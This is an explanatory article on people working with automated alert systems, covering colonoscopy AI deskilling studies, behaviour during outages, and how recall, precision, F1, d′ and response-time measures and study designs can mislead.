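A person can add detections only by finding events that the system missed, and removes them by rejecting true alerts. The share of events that the two find together is

joint recall = system's recall × share of true alerts accepted + (1 − system's recall) × share of system misses found

In the invented watch, the operator finds 3 of the 10 events that the system missed but rejects 9 of its 90 true alerts, so together they detect six fewer events than the system alone. At the same rates, an operator would add more detections than they removed if the system's recall were below 75 percent. Above that, the system misses too few events for the operator to make up for the true alerts they reject. An operator who sees only flagged cases can remove detections but cannot add any.

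In *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) asked people to match faces with help from a simulated face-recognition system. The participants overruled many of the system's correct decisions, and Carragher and Hancock concluded that the person limited the team's performance.

The operator's check is still useful despite the lost detections because it removes false alerts. In the invented watch, the operator detects six fewer events than the system alone but makes 442 fewer false reports. Raising the system's alert threshold would be a much worse way to get the same reduction, because the system would then detect only about 65 events, compared with the operator's 84. Acting on every alert would still be better if missing an event were more than about 74 times as bad as a false report and there were enough staff to respond to all 585 alerts.

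## Does unassisted detection get worse after long use of alerts?

It might, but the evidence is thin and contradictory. In a Polish study from 2025, experienced doctors working without AI found precancerous polyps (adenomas) in fewer patients after their clinics introduced AI than before. Studies in Norway and Japan found no such decline. If AI did cause the Polish decline, a change in how the doctors searched is a more likely reason than a lasting loss of skill.

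### Attention, habit and skill

People who work with alerts can come to find less for different reasons. While the alerts are on, they may pay less attention to the evidence, which is the complacency described earlier. That should end once they know the system is off. But they may also keep searching the way they learned to search with alerts. An endoscopist, the doctor who performs a colonoscopy, might move the camera along because no alert box has appeared, even when the system is off. People may also lose skill, so that an endoscopist no longer recognizes a flat polyp in plain view.

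Researchers use "deskilling" to mean a loss of skill, and often a change of habit too. The difference matters because a habit might fade within days or weeks of working without alerts, while a lost skill could take much longer to rebuild. To distinguish the two, a study would have to test the same people before they had alerts, immediately after the alerts stopped, and again some time later. Recording where people look, and for how long, would also help.

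### The Polish colonoscopy study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. The centres introduced polyp-detection software between 25 November and 14 December 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The software then switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

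The researchers used records to compare unassisted colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the software was introduced with those from roughly the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the software. They also left out doctors who had not worked in both periods.

| | Without AI, before its introduction | Without AI, after its introduction | With AI |
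|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Colonoscopies in which the doctor found an adenoma | 226 | 145 | 186 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The unassisted detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

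The doctors found advanced adenomas, which carry a higher risk of cancer, at about the same rate in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy). They found cancer in six patients before the introduction and eight after. Any adenomas they overlooked were therefore probably less dangerous ones, although these counts are too small to be sure.

Detection fell most at the two centres with the highest initial rates, from 39.7 to 27.6 percent and from 29.4 to 21.0 percent. At the other two, it fell from 22.9 to 19.0 percent and from 21.7 to 20.9 percent. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That would explain why detection fell further at some centres than others, but it would explain the overall fall only if the doctors' results had been unusually good in the first period.

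### Other explanations for the fall

All four centres introduced the software within three weeks of one another, and the study had no comparison centre without it. Anything else that changed that winter could therefore look like an effect of AI. Choosing AI days at random doesn't solve this problem, because it makes patients comparable only within the second period.

The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggests that the busier schedule may have left doctors with less time or made them more tired. But the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, so if the doctors had also been doing screening colonoscopies until January,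 their total workload rose by less than this count.

The change in patients is harder to rule out as an explanation. The second group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but it was younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6 percent of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8 percent of younger ones. The researchers adjusted for age only by dividing patients at 60, and they did not know why more than a third of the patients had been referred.

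Margaret Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, also thinks that differences between the patients probably remained after the adjustment (*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, 2025). Zhou adds that the study did not report withdrawal time, the time doctors spend inspecting the bowel as they pull the camera back. This omission matters because doctors who withdrew the camera faster would find fewer adenomas, and they might have hurried because they were busy or because they had come to depend on the software.

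Another reason for doubt is that the detection rate with AI, 25.3 percent, was lower than the doctors' rate before they had AI, although this difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI improved detection only relative to an unassisted rate that its use had already reduced, a possibility that also affects the choice of baseline in trials. A simpler explanation is that patients in the second period had fewer adenomas, which would lower the rate both with and without AI.

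### Was it a loss of skill?

Even if AI caused the fall, three months is a short time to lose a skill. The 734 assisted colonoscopies average about 39 per doctor, although the doctors may have done others that the study left out. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much over a short period. They use this argument to rule out a gradual change unrelated to AI, but it applies equally to a lasting loss of skill caused by AI.

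Their own explanation is closer to a change of habit. They think doctors who regularly rely on AI may become less motivated, focused and responsible when they have to decide without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, in which people moved their eyes less when AI helped them look for polyps. This supports the idea that people search less while alerts are on, but it can't show whether they keep searching less when the alerts are off.

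In a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a less worrying interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors with reliable software may spend less effort scanning every frame and more on exposing the whole bowel lining or judging which growths matter. This would be harmless while the software worked, and would become unsafe only if nobody maintained the skills needed without it. The Polish study did not measure how the doctors divided their effort, so its data cannot be used to test this idea. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors described the study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

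### Studies in Norway and Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They analysed 5,013 colonoscopies from November 2021 to June 2025 and measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Yuichi Mori is also an author of the Polish study.

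| | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found polyps in more patients while they had AI. Once the AI was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its original rate. Of the six experienced doctors, three did worse than before they had AI and three did better. The researchers had expected the gains from AI to last, but found no clear evidence that they did.

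This is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the last phase and the first was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end corresponds to a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it could not detect a decline that affected only those. Since AI had not helped the experienced doctors, they may also have paid it little attention and had no reason to change how they searched.

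Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they were tested, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A habit formed while using AI might therefore have lowered detection in Poland but faded in Norway. The experienced Norwegian doctors performed their last-phase colonoscopies about four months, on average, after those with AI, so a drop in detection lasting a week or two would hardly have affected their results.

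The Japanese study does not fit this explanation well. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one centre for three years (53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026). Half of the centre's examination rooms had AI, so the doctors worked with and without it over the same period, as in Poland.

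The researchers divided the doctors into those whose adenoma detection rate was at least 25 percent before AI was introduced and those whose rate was lower. They used a running total to track changes in each group's detection. In unassisted colonoscopies, the higher-rate group continued to improve, and the lower-rate group showed no significant change.

But no group of doctors worked entirely without AI, so ordinary practice may have produced the improvement and hidden some harm. The researchers also did not assign patients to rooms at random. They matched the assisted and unassisted patients on known characteristics, yet doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the unassisted group and 16 in an assisted group of the same size. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) attributes this gap mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients, and concedes that the effects of AI are hard to separate from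 skills the doctors gained by using it.

Doctors who learn a skill with AI may differ from those who already had it before using AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies. Their study included only six people and compared doctors trained in different ways, rather than following the same doctors before and after using AI.

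| Study | Did it follow the same people? | When they worked without AI | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Yes, 19 doctors for about six months | On alternate days or similar, while still using AI | Detection fell |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Yes, 13 doctors through three phases | After the removal of AI | No significant change |
| Okumura and colleagues | Yes, 53 doctors over three years | In other rooms, while still using AI | No decline |
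| Orzeszko and colleagues | No, it compared six doctors by training | After training | Better after training with AI |

Reviews from 2026 are rightly cautious. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the findings inconsistent, and *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the Polish result as a signal that needs confirmation. Outside medicine, the video annotators became slower after losing their high-precision AI, but they had used it for only two to three weeks, which again suggests habit more than lost skill.

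Budzyń and his colleagues cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that too much automation has weakened pilots' manual skills, though flying by hand is a different kind of skill from detection. A pilot on autopilot stops flying by hand, while an endoscopist with alerts still looks at the bowel throughout the examination, so one would expect pilots' skills to fade faster. An alert system that hides unflagged cases is more like autopilot, because its operators no longer practise searching those cases.

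### When the alert system stops working

During an outage, detection depends on people who are used to alerts. Their results from before the system arrived may be out of date, and results from people who have never used alerts may be a poor guide. Even the Polish study is an imperfect test, because its doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced, so they had regular practice. A nurse whose monitors have run every day for years may have had no practice working without them when they fail.

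In the invented watch, the operator finds 70 events unassisted. If that total fell by about a fifth, as the Polish detection rate did, the operator would find about 55 during an outage.

An unnoticed outage could be much worse, because the operator would still treat silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. If that assumption halved the operator's recall on all events, as it did on the system's misses in the example, the operator would find only 35 of them.

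| Situation | Events found out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Alerts working | 84 |
| Known outage, no decline in the operator's own recall | 70 |
| Known outage, recall down by a fifth | 55 |
| Unnoticed outage, recall down by half | 35 |

On these figures, knowing about the outage prevents 20 missed events, more than the 15 caused by the decline in unassisted recall. This supports Bainbridge's view that automatic systems should fail obviously.

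The decline alone would not be a reason to give up alerts. Compared with someone who never had alerts, the operator finds 14 more events while the system works and 15 fewer during a known outage. The system would have to be down nearly half the time before alerts reduced the total number of events found, or about 29 percent of the time if the outages went unnoticed. These thresholds hold only if events are equally common during an outage, but a power cut or cyberattack could disable the alerts and create more emergencies at the same time.

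An outage can also leave too few people for the work, even if none of them has lost any skill. In the MASAI trial, AI reduced the number of readings needed for breast screening. A screening programme that cut its staff because of such a reduction would struggle to return to two readers per woman at short notice.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance separately with and without AI. A hospital that measures only assisted detection could see good results for years while its staff became less able to work through an outage. Hospitals would also need to repeat the unassisted measurement as staff change, because some staff may never have done the job without alerts.

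## When do recall, precision, F1 and response time mislead?

These measures can change even when the operator's ability has not. Precision and F1 fall as events become rarer. Recall looks too high if nobody searches for the events that everyone missed. The average response time can rise because alerts helped the operator find more events.

### When events become rarer

In the invented watch of 10,000 intervals, the operator with alerts finds 84 of the 100 events and makes 53 false reports, for an F1 of 0.71. If only 10 events occurred and the operator performed equally well, they would still find 84 percent of events and make a false report in about 0.54 percent of the intervals without one. On average, that is 8.4 events found and 53.5 false reports, so precision would fall from 61 to 14 percent and F1 from 0.71 to 0.23.

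In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) calculated the same effect for a detector with 80 percent recall and a 10 percent false-alert rate. The detector's F1 was 0.842 when half of the cases were events and 0.016 when one in a thousand was. A hospital with few emergencies could therefore appear to have worse nurses than one with many, even if the nurses were equally good.

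*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) points out that the base rate can also change which of two detectors looks better. At a base rate of 1 percent, the operator with alerts has a much higher F1 than the alert system alone (0.71 against 0.26). If half of the intervals contained an event and neither changed its hit rate or false-alarm rate, the system would score slightly higher (0.92 against 0.91). False reports reduce F1 less when fewer intervals are event-free, so the system's higher recall would put it ahead.

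Many laboratory experiments have base rates like that. Failures occurred in half the trials in Dixon's gauge-watching experiment, for example. A researcher can use the hit rate and false-alarm rate from such an experiment to calculate precision and F1 at a realistic base rate. The result is only a rough guide, because people are less inclined to report events when events are rare, so both rates would probably change.

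### How F1 weighs the two kinds of error

F1 can also be written as

F1 = 2 × hits / (number of reports + number of events)

In this form of F1, another report with probability p of being correct adds 2p to the top of the fraction on average and 1 to the bottom, so it raises F1 only if p is greater than half the current F1. For the operator with alerts, p must be above about 35 percent.

An operator who thinks a miss is 58 times as bad as a false report should report any interval with more than a 1 in 59 (1.7 percent) chance of containing an event. By that standard, the operator should report an interval with a 10 percent chance, but doing so would lower their F1. At an F1 of 0.71, operators improve their score by acting as if a miss were about 1.8 times as bad as a false report, and at 0.23, about 7.6 times as bad. Neither ratio is based on how much harm the errors do.

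Baygin and colleagues compared five ways of setting the threshold of a simulated detector and found that the higher the F1, the higher the cost. In their test, 10 percent of cases were events and a miss cost 20 times as much as a false alarm. The threshold chosen to maximise F1 had an F1 of 0.74 and the highest cost, at 473.5 units per 1,000 cases. The threshold chosen to keep recall at 95 percent or more had the lowest F1, at 0.52, and the lowest cost, at 274 units per 1,000 cases.

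Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, assessed 32 performance measures by two standards. One was whether a model with the correct probabilities would get the best expected score. The other was whether the measure had a clear purpose, either describing statistical performance or taking proper account of the costs of errors. F1 was the only measure that met neither. Among the measures they recommend is net benefit, which counts hits and subtracts false reports according to their relative cost:

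net benefit = (hits − false reports / R) / number of cases

Here R is the number of false reports that would be as bad as one miss. Reasonable people choose different values of R. For a model that helps surgeons decide how extensively to operate on an ovarian tumour, clinicians from several countries accepted from 1.5 to 19 unnecessary major operations for each one that a patient with cancer needed. A study can report net benefit across a range of R values so that readers can see whether the choice changes the result.

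The next table compares the scores for the operator with alerts, assuming that the watch lasts ten eight-hour shifts and that a miss is as bad as 58 false reports. Net benefit is per event rather than per case, so a perfect score is 1 at either base rate.

| Score | 100 events | 10 events |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Precision | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| F1 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| d′ | 3.55 | 3.55 |
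| False reports per hour | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Net benefit per event | 0.83 | 0.75 |

Net benefit per event falls a little because the operator makes as many false reports as before but has fewer events to find. d′ stays the same, which makes it the best of these scores for comparing ability at different base rates. But d′ does not show whether the operator's criterion suits how serious misses and false reports are, and it requires a count of event-free intervals. An hour of heart-rate data has no natural unit to count, unlike a set of bags or mammograms. *EEGAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that analyse brain recordings, scores seizure detection without counting correct rejections.

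When researchers divide continuous data into intervals, the interval length they choose affects d′. If they split the same watch into 100,000 intervals instead of 10,000, and each event still occupies one interval, the 53 false reports now come from 99,900 event-free intervals. This raises d′ from 3.55 to about 4.3, although the operator has done nothing differently.

False reports per hour avoid this problem and are easy to relate to workload. Critical care clinicians who used automated detection software said overwhelmingly that a low false-alarm rate mattered most to them (Ziyabari, Shah and colleagues, 2017, *Objective evaluation metrics for automatic classification of EEG events*). But a system that never raised an alert would score perfectly on this measure, so it should be reported with recall.

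### Events that nobody counted

Calculating recall requires knowing how many events there were. Staff often investigate only the cases that the system or the operator flagged, so they never learn about events that both missed.

In the invented watch, the system flags 90 events and the operator finds three of the other ten, leaving seven that neither detects. If staff investigate every alert and every report by the operator, they will know of 93 events, and the operator's recall will seem to be 84 / 93, or 90 percent. During a watch without alerts, they would investigate only the operator's reports, so the 70 events the operator found would be the only known events and recall would seem to be 100 percent. Alerts would appear to reduce recall from 100 to 90 percent, although they had raised it from 70 to 84 percent.

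Medical researchers call this verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, explain it with an invented screening study of 500 people:

| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

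Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91 percent. But only a tenth of the people with normal scans had a biopsy. If the other nine-tenths had cancer at the same rate, the scan missed about 50 cancers in the whole group, and its recall was 67 / 117, or 57 percent.

This correction assumes that no other sign of cancer influenced which people doctors chose for biopsy. If one did, people with normal scans who had a biopsy would be more likely to have cancer than those who did not, and the correction would be too large. An organisation that monitors alerts can avoid this problem by checking a random sample of the intervals in which neither the system nor the operator reported anything.

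The sample has to be large, because it will contain very few missed events, so each one can change the corrected recall substantially. In Cronin and Vickers's example, finding two cancers instead of five among the 40 biopsies would raise the corrected recall from 57 to 77 percent, and finding none would raise it to 100 percent. They also re-examined a real study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected recall of 100 percent. One missed case among the women who had the full examination would have reduced it to 70 percent.

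In the invented watch, seven of the roughly 9,400 intervals with no alert and no report contain an event, so the true recall is 84 percent. If staff checked 500 of these intervals at random, they would find none of the seven about two times in three, and recall would still seem to be 90 percent. If they found one, they would estimate that about 19 events had gone unnoticed and put recall at 75 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, they would need to check about a third of these intervals.

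Staff can use their time better by checking more of the intervals in which the system came close to raising an alert, and fewer of the rest. They then have to weight each event they find by one divided by the probability that they would have checked its interval. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) presents newer corrections based on the same principle. No correction can help if the sample happens to contain no missed events.

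A related bias arises when staff check flagged and unflagged cases by different methods. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better method for the flagged cases makes a test's recall and false-alert rate look better than they are. Breast-screening trials have this problem because they rely on interval cancers to identify missed cases among women who were not called back. Verification bias was once very common in medical research, and may still be. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54 percent of 112 studies in major journals.

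Even when experts check everything, they may disagree about what counts as an event. Researchers studying seizures in newborns sometimes keep only the parts of a recording that all the experts agree on. Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues (2025), in *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing*, note that this can discard informative data. It probably also makes the test easier, since the parts experts disagree on are likely to be hard for an operator or a system too.

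### What counts as a hit in continuous monitoring?

When a monitor runs continuously, a researcher has to decide which alerts belong to which events, because an alert may sound a minute late or five times during one event. Suppose ten patients deteriorate. The monitor first alerts within 30 seconds for six of them, after about 90 seconds for two, and never for the other two. For each of the eight patients it detects, it sounds three alerts, a minute apart. It also sounds four such groups of three when nothing is wrong, so there are 36 alerts altogether.

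| Time allowed for a hit | Repeated alerts | Hits | False alerts | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Merged into one | 8 | 4 | 80% | 67% | 0.73 |
| 30 seconds | Merged into one | 6 | 6 | 60% | 50% | 0.55 |
| 2 minutes | Each repeat is a false alert | 8 | 28 | 80% | 22% | 0.35 |
| 30 seconds | Each repeat is a false alert | 6 | 30 | 60% | 17% | 0.26 |

The same 36 alerts produce an F1 from 0.26 to 0.73. The shorter time limit lowers both recall and precision because each late alert counts as both a miss and a false alert.

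A generous time limit can let false alerts count as hits by luck. If an intensive-care bed had 350 alarms a day at random times, and a researcher accepted any alarm in the ten minutes after an event began, recall would be about 91 percent even though the alarms carried no information. Real alarms come in clusters, so they would match fewer events by chance. A researcher can estimate this effect by moving all the alarms to random times and scoring them again.

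*SzCORE* (Dan, Pale and colleagues, 2024) proposes common rules for scoring seizure detectors. A seizure counts as detected if an alert overlaps any part of the period from 30 seconds before the seizure starts to 60 seconds after it ends. The rules merge detections less than 90 seconds apart and split those longer than five minutes. These limits suit seizures, which rarely last more than five minutes, but other kinds of event would need different ones.

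Counting any overlap as a hit rewards very long alerts. Kljajic and colleagues point out that a detector that always signals a seizure would find every seizure, and might add only one false detection because the signal never stops. The five-minute limit reduces this problem by splitting one endless alert into many. Researchers can also score every second separately, but long events then dominate the result. If a recording contains one seizure of 1,000 seconds and two of 10 seconds, a detector that finds only the long one has a recall of 98 percent when scored by second and 33 percent when scored by seizure. Dan and colleagues recommend reporting both scores.

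Point adjustment, a scoring rule that mixes counting by event with counting by moment, misled researchers for years. Under this rule, a detector that flags any moment of an event gets credit for every moment of it, while false alerts still count moment by moment. Suppose a detector flags 1 percent of all seconds at random, each event lasts 300 seconds, and events take up 5 percent of the time. The detector will flag at least one second in 95 percent of the events. Point adjustment gives it a precision of 83 percent and raises its F1 from 0.02 to 0.89.

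Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, credits Kim and colleagues with showing in 2022 that random scores could earn a nearly perfect F1 this way. Lyu tested several replacement measures on six datasets, and none rewarded random detectors that had a single try. On some measures, though, random detectors could easily score well when only the best of many tries counted. A stricter version of the rule accepts a detection only near the start of an event. In *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026), the first detection has to come within the first five time steps.

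### Response times that leave out missed events

Studies often report the average response time for the events that people found, and that average can rise even when alerts help. Suppose an operator without alerts finds 70 of 100 events, each after 20 seconds. With alerts, the operator finds the same 70 after 16 seconds each, and another 14 that are harder to recognise after 50 seconds each. The average rises to (70 × 16 + 14 × 50) / 84, or 21.7 seconds, so the operator seems slower despite finding the original 70 events faster and 14 more that were previously missed.

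| | Without alerts | With alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Average for the events found | 20 s | 21.7 s |
| Average for the 70 events found both times | 20 s | 16 s |
| Time taken to find half of all 100 events | 20 s | 16 s |
| Events found within a minute | 70 | 84 |
| Average for all 100 events, counting each miss as 5 minutes | 104 s | 66 s |

The bias also works in the other direction. An operator who stopped looking for difficult events would have a shorter average response time but lower recall.

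The last three rows of the table include the missed events, which is the principle of survival analysis. Medical researchers developed these methods to study how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study. Here, an event "survives" until someone finds it. The usual estimate of the share of events still unfound at time t multiplies together, for every moment up to t at which someone found an event,

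1 − (events found at that moment / events still unfound just before it)

If a recording stops while an event is in progress and undetected, the event counts as undetected until that point and then leaves the calculation. The method assumes that someone would have detected it at the same rate as the others. This is reasonable if the recording stopped for an unrelated reason, but wrong if the event itself ended. Suppose 30 of 100 seizures stop by themselves after 10 seconds, before anyone notices, and the operator detects the other 70 after 20 seconds. A researcher who removed the 30 at 10 seconds would conclude that the operator had detected 100 percent of seizures by 20 seconds. Those 30 should stay in the calculation as undetected events.

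Response time also has to be measured from the start of the event. Suppose one monitor sounds 10 seconds after a patient's breathing fails, and the nurse responds 15 seconds later. Another waits for stronger evidence and sounds after 40 seconds, but the nurse responds in 8 because its alarms are more often true. The second monitor looks nearly twice as fast when response time is measured from the alarm, even though the patient waits 48 seconds for a response instead of 25. Measuring from the alarm also leaves out events that never trigger one.

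The true start of an event can be hard to identify, as Dan and colleagues note for seizures, where brain activity may change gradually. If experts disagree by 30 seconds about when events began, a five-second difference in response time between two conditions means little unless both use the same recordings and start times.

Some claims about speed concern throughput rather than response time. Joshi and colleagues report that their ranked list made reviewers of public health data 54 times faster than they were with the previous system, measured by events recorded per minute. The reviewers spent less time searching for each event they recorded, but the figure doesn't measure how long an outbreak had been under way when they noticed it.

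### Gains that hide losses

A rise in total recall can hide events that people or systems used to find and now miss. *STRAL* (Ndichu and Ozawa, 2026) measured this for software that decides which security alerts analysts should see. A fixed version and a version that kept learning both processed the same stream of about 845,000 alerts, of which 16,077 were important.

| | Important alerts |
|---|---|
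| Both versions passed them on | 3,477 |
| Only the fixed version did | 2,328 |
| Only the learning version did | 3,000 |
| Neither did | 7,272 |

The learning version missed 40 percent of the important alerts that the fixed version caught, even though overall recall rose from 36.1 to 40.3 percent. Recall rose from 18.1 to 32.4 percent for new types of alert but fell from 52.5 to 47.4 percent for types that had appeared in the original training data. An organisation that relied on the software to catch familiar problems would therefore have been worse off. The learning version also passed on 3,517 unimportant alerts, compared with 1,400 for the fixed version.

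That study compared two versions of a program, but totals can hide the same kind of change in people's performance. In the invented watch, the operator finds 70 events without alerts and 84 with them. Given how those totals divide between events the system flagged and events it missed, the operator with alerts must have missed at least 3 of the original 70, and may have missed as many as 15, but new finds outnumbered these losses. Only an event-by-event comparison can show the exact number lost.

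However, some turnover happens by chance. If an operator has a 70 percent chance of finding each of 100 events, independently on each attempt, a second attempt without alerts will on average miss 21 of the events found the first time and find 21 new ones. Losses with alerts are therefore evidence of harm only if they exceed what the operator would lose by repeating the task without alerts, or are concentrated among events the system missed. Ndichu and Ozawa's comparison avoids this problem because their fixed program would make the same decisions every time.

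Averages across people can also hide losses. For cancers that appeared as a mass, the seven radiologists in *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system* had an average recall of 74.3 percent without computer marks and 73.3 percent with them. The three more experienced radiologists improved from 68.9 to 75.6 percent, while the four less experienced ones fell from 78.3 to 71.7 percent. With so few radiologists, the whole pattern could be due to chance, but the average would hide it either way.

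## How should a study compare assisted with unassisted detection?

In a fair comparison, the same people judge similar cases with and without alerts, in a balanced order, and events are about as rare as they are at work. Such a study seldom includes enough events that the system misses to show how people cope with them, so researchers usually need a second study in which they choose the system failures in advance.

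### Order and memory

The simplest design has everyone judge each case twice, first without alerts and then with them. In *Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Detecting Chest Pathologies*, three readers judged chest X-rays unaided, waited a month, and judged them again with the software's labels and boxes. With this design, researchers cannot separate the effect of the alerts from the effects of practice or remembering the images.

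A crossover design balances the order of assisted and unassisted sessions. In the first session, readers judge half of the cases with alerts and the other half without, and in the second they swap. Suppose alerts raise recall by 6 percentage points, and practice raises it by 4 points in the second session. If readers judged every case without alerts first, the measured gain would be 10 points. In the crossover, the gain would be 10 points for the cases judged without alerts first and 2 points for the rest, which average to the correct 6.

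The gap between the sessions, called the washout period, gives readers time to forget the cases. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US regulator's guidance for makers of radiology detection software, recommends at least four weeks. In the studies covered by the systematic review *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, washout periods ranged from one week to six months. Four studies had no washout period, and another four did not report any precaution against readers remembering the cases.

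Memory may matter less than these rules suggest. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, had five experts read the same 200 sets of mammograms twice under identical conditions. Both times, their median recall was 70 percent and they correctly cleared 82 percent of the cancer-free breasts. But five readers are too few to rule out a small effect of memory.

People can forget the images between sessions and still keep search habits they formed while using alerts. If people who start with alerts search less thoroughly afterwards, their unassisted results will suffer and the alerts will look better than they are. If they remember where an alert box was, their unassisted results will improve and the alerts will look worse than they are. A crossover cancels only those effects that are equally strong in both orders. Researchers can check for the rest by analysing the first session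 separately, since nobody has seen any case twice by then, but this leaves them with half the data.

In a sequential design, readers judge a case unaided, then immediately see the alerts and answer again. This reduces random variation, because the same person gives both answers within minutes. But the second answer also benefits from extra time, and readers may be less careful with the first because they know alerts will follow. To discourage this carelessness, the FDA suggests withholding the alerts from a random selection of cases and telling readers which ones only after they have given their unaided answer. A control condition in which people look again without alerts would account for the extra time.

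The choice also depends on how people will use the system. A sequential test suits software that shows its marks only after an unaided reading. It is a poor test of software that shows them from the start, because it cannot measure how a misplaced mark distracts someone during the first reading.

### Readers and cases are both samples

If five radiologists each read the same 100 cancers, the study has 500 readings, but the readings are not independent. One radiologist may benefit from alerts much more than another, and one unusual tumour may mislead all five. Multi-reader multi-case analysis accounts for both by treating the readers and cases as samples of all possible readers and cases.

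If every reader judges every case, the uncertainty in the measured effect of alerts is approximately

variance = (variance between readers / readers) + (variance between cases / cases) + (remaining variance / (readers × cases))

Suppose these three variances for the change in recall are 0.0025, 0.04 and 0.20. With five readers and 100 cancers, the standard error is 3.6 percentage points. Treating the 500 readings as independent would give 2.2 points. A measured gain of 6 points would then be statistically significant, but it would not be in the correct analysis.

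Adding cases cannot make up for having very few readers. With 1,000 cancers instead of 100, the standard error would fall only from 3.6 to 2.4 points, because the five readers would still differ from one another. Twenty readers with the original 100 cancers would reduce it to 2.5 points and need only 2,000 readings instead of 5,000.

A study can use a split-plot design, in which researchers divide readers and cases into groups and each group of readers judges only its own cases. *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* used this design with 61 readers, and 8 to 11 of them judged each set of 60 examinations. Splitting the cases lets more readers take part without anyone having to judge hundreds of scans twice.

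### Why tests with frequent events can mislead

Laboratory tests often contain far more events than real work does. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America have breast cancer, whereas half of the images in a standard laboratory search contain a target. People miss more targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment that Kunar describes, people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

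Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found a similar difference among professionals. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, which raised the share of women with cancer only from about 0.3 to 1 percent. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session, knowing it was a study. Radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in normal work and 12 percent in the test. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed.

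Part of this change was that the radiologists reported cancer more readily. False reports rose from 20 to 27 percent of the healthy cases, though this increase could be due to chance. But if the radiologists had only become readier to report, the fall in misses from 30 to 12 percent should have come with a rise in false reports to about 42 percent. They also seem to have distinguished cancers from healthy tissue better in the test, with a d′ of about 1.8 instead of 1.4. The base rate may therefore not explain the whole difference, since the setting changed too.

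Expectation alone can shift the criterion. In *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* (2016), 33 radiologists searched the same 47 chest X-rays with clinical histories that suggested different chances of disease, and they reported disease too often when they expected more of it. Hiding the exact base rate only partly solves this problem. The readers in *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, for example, knew that their cases contained extra cancers but not how many.

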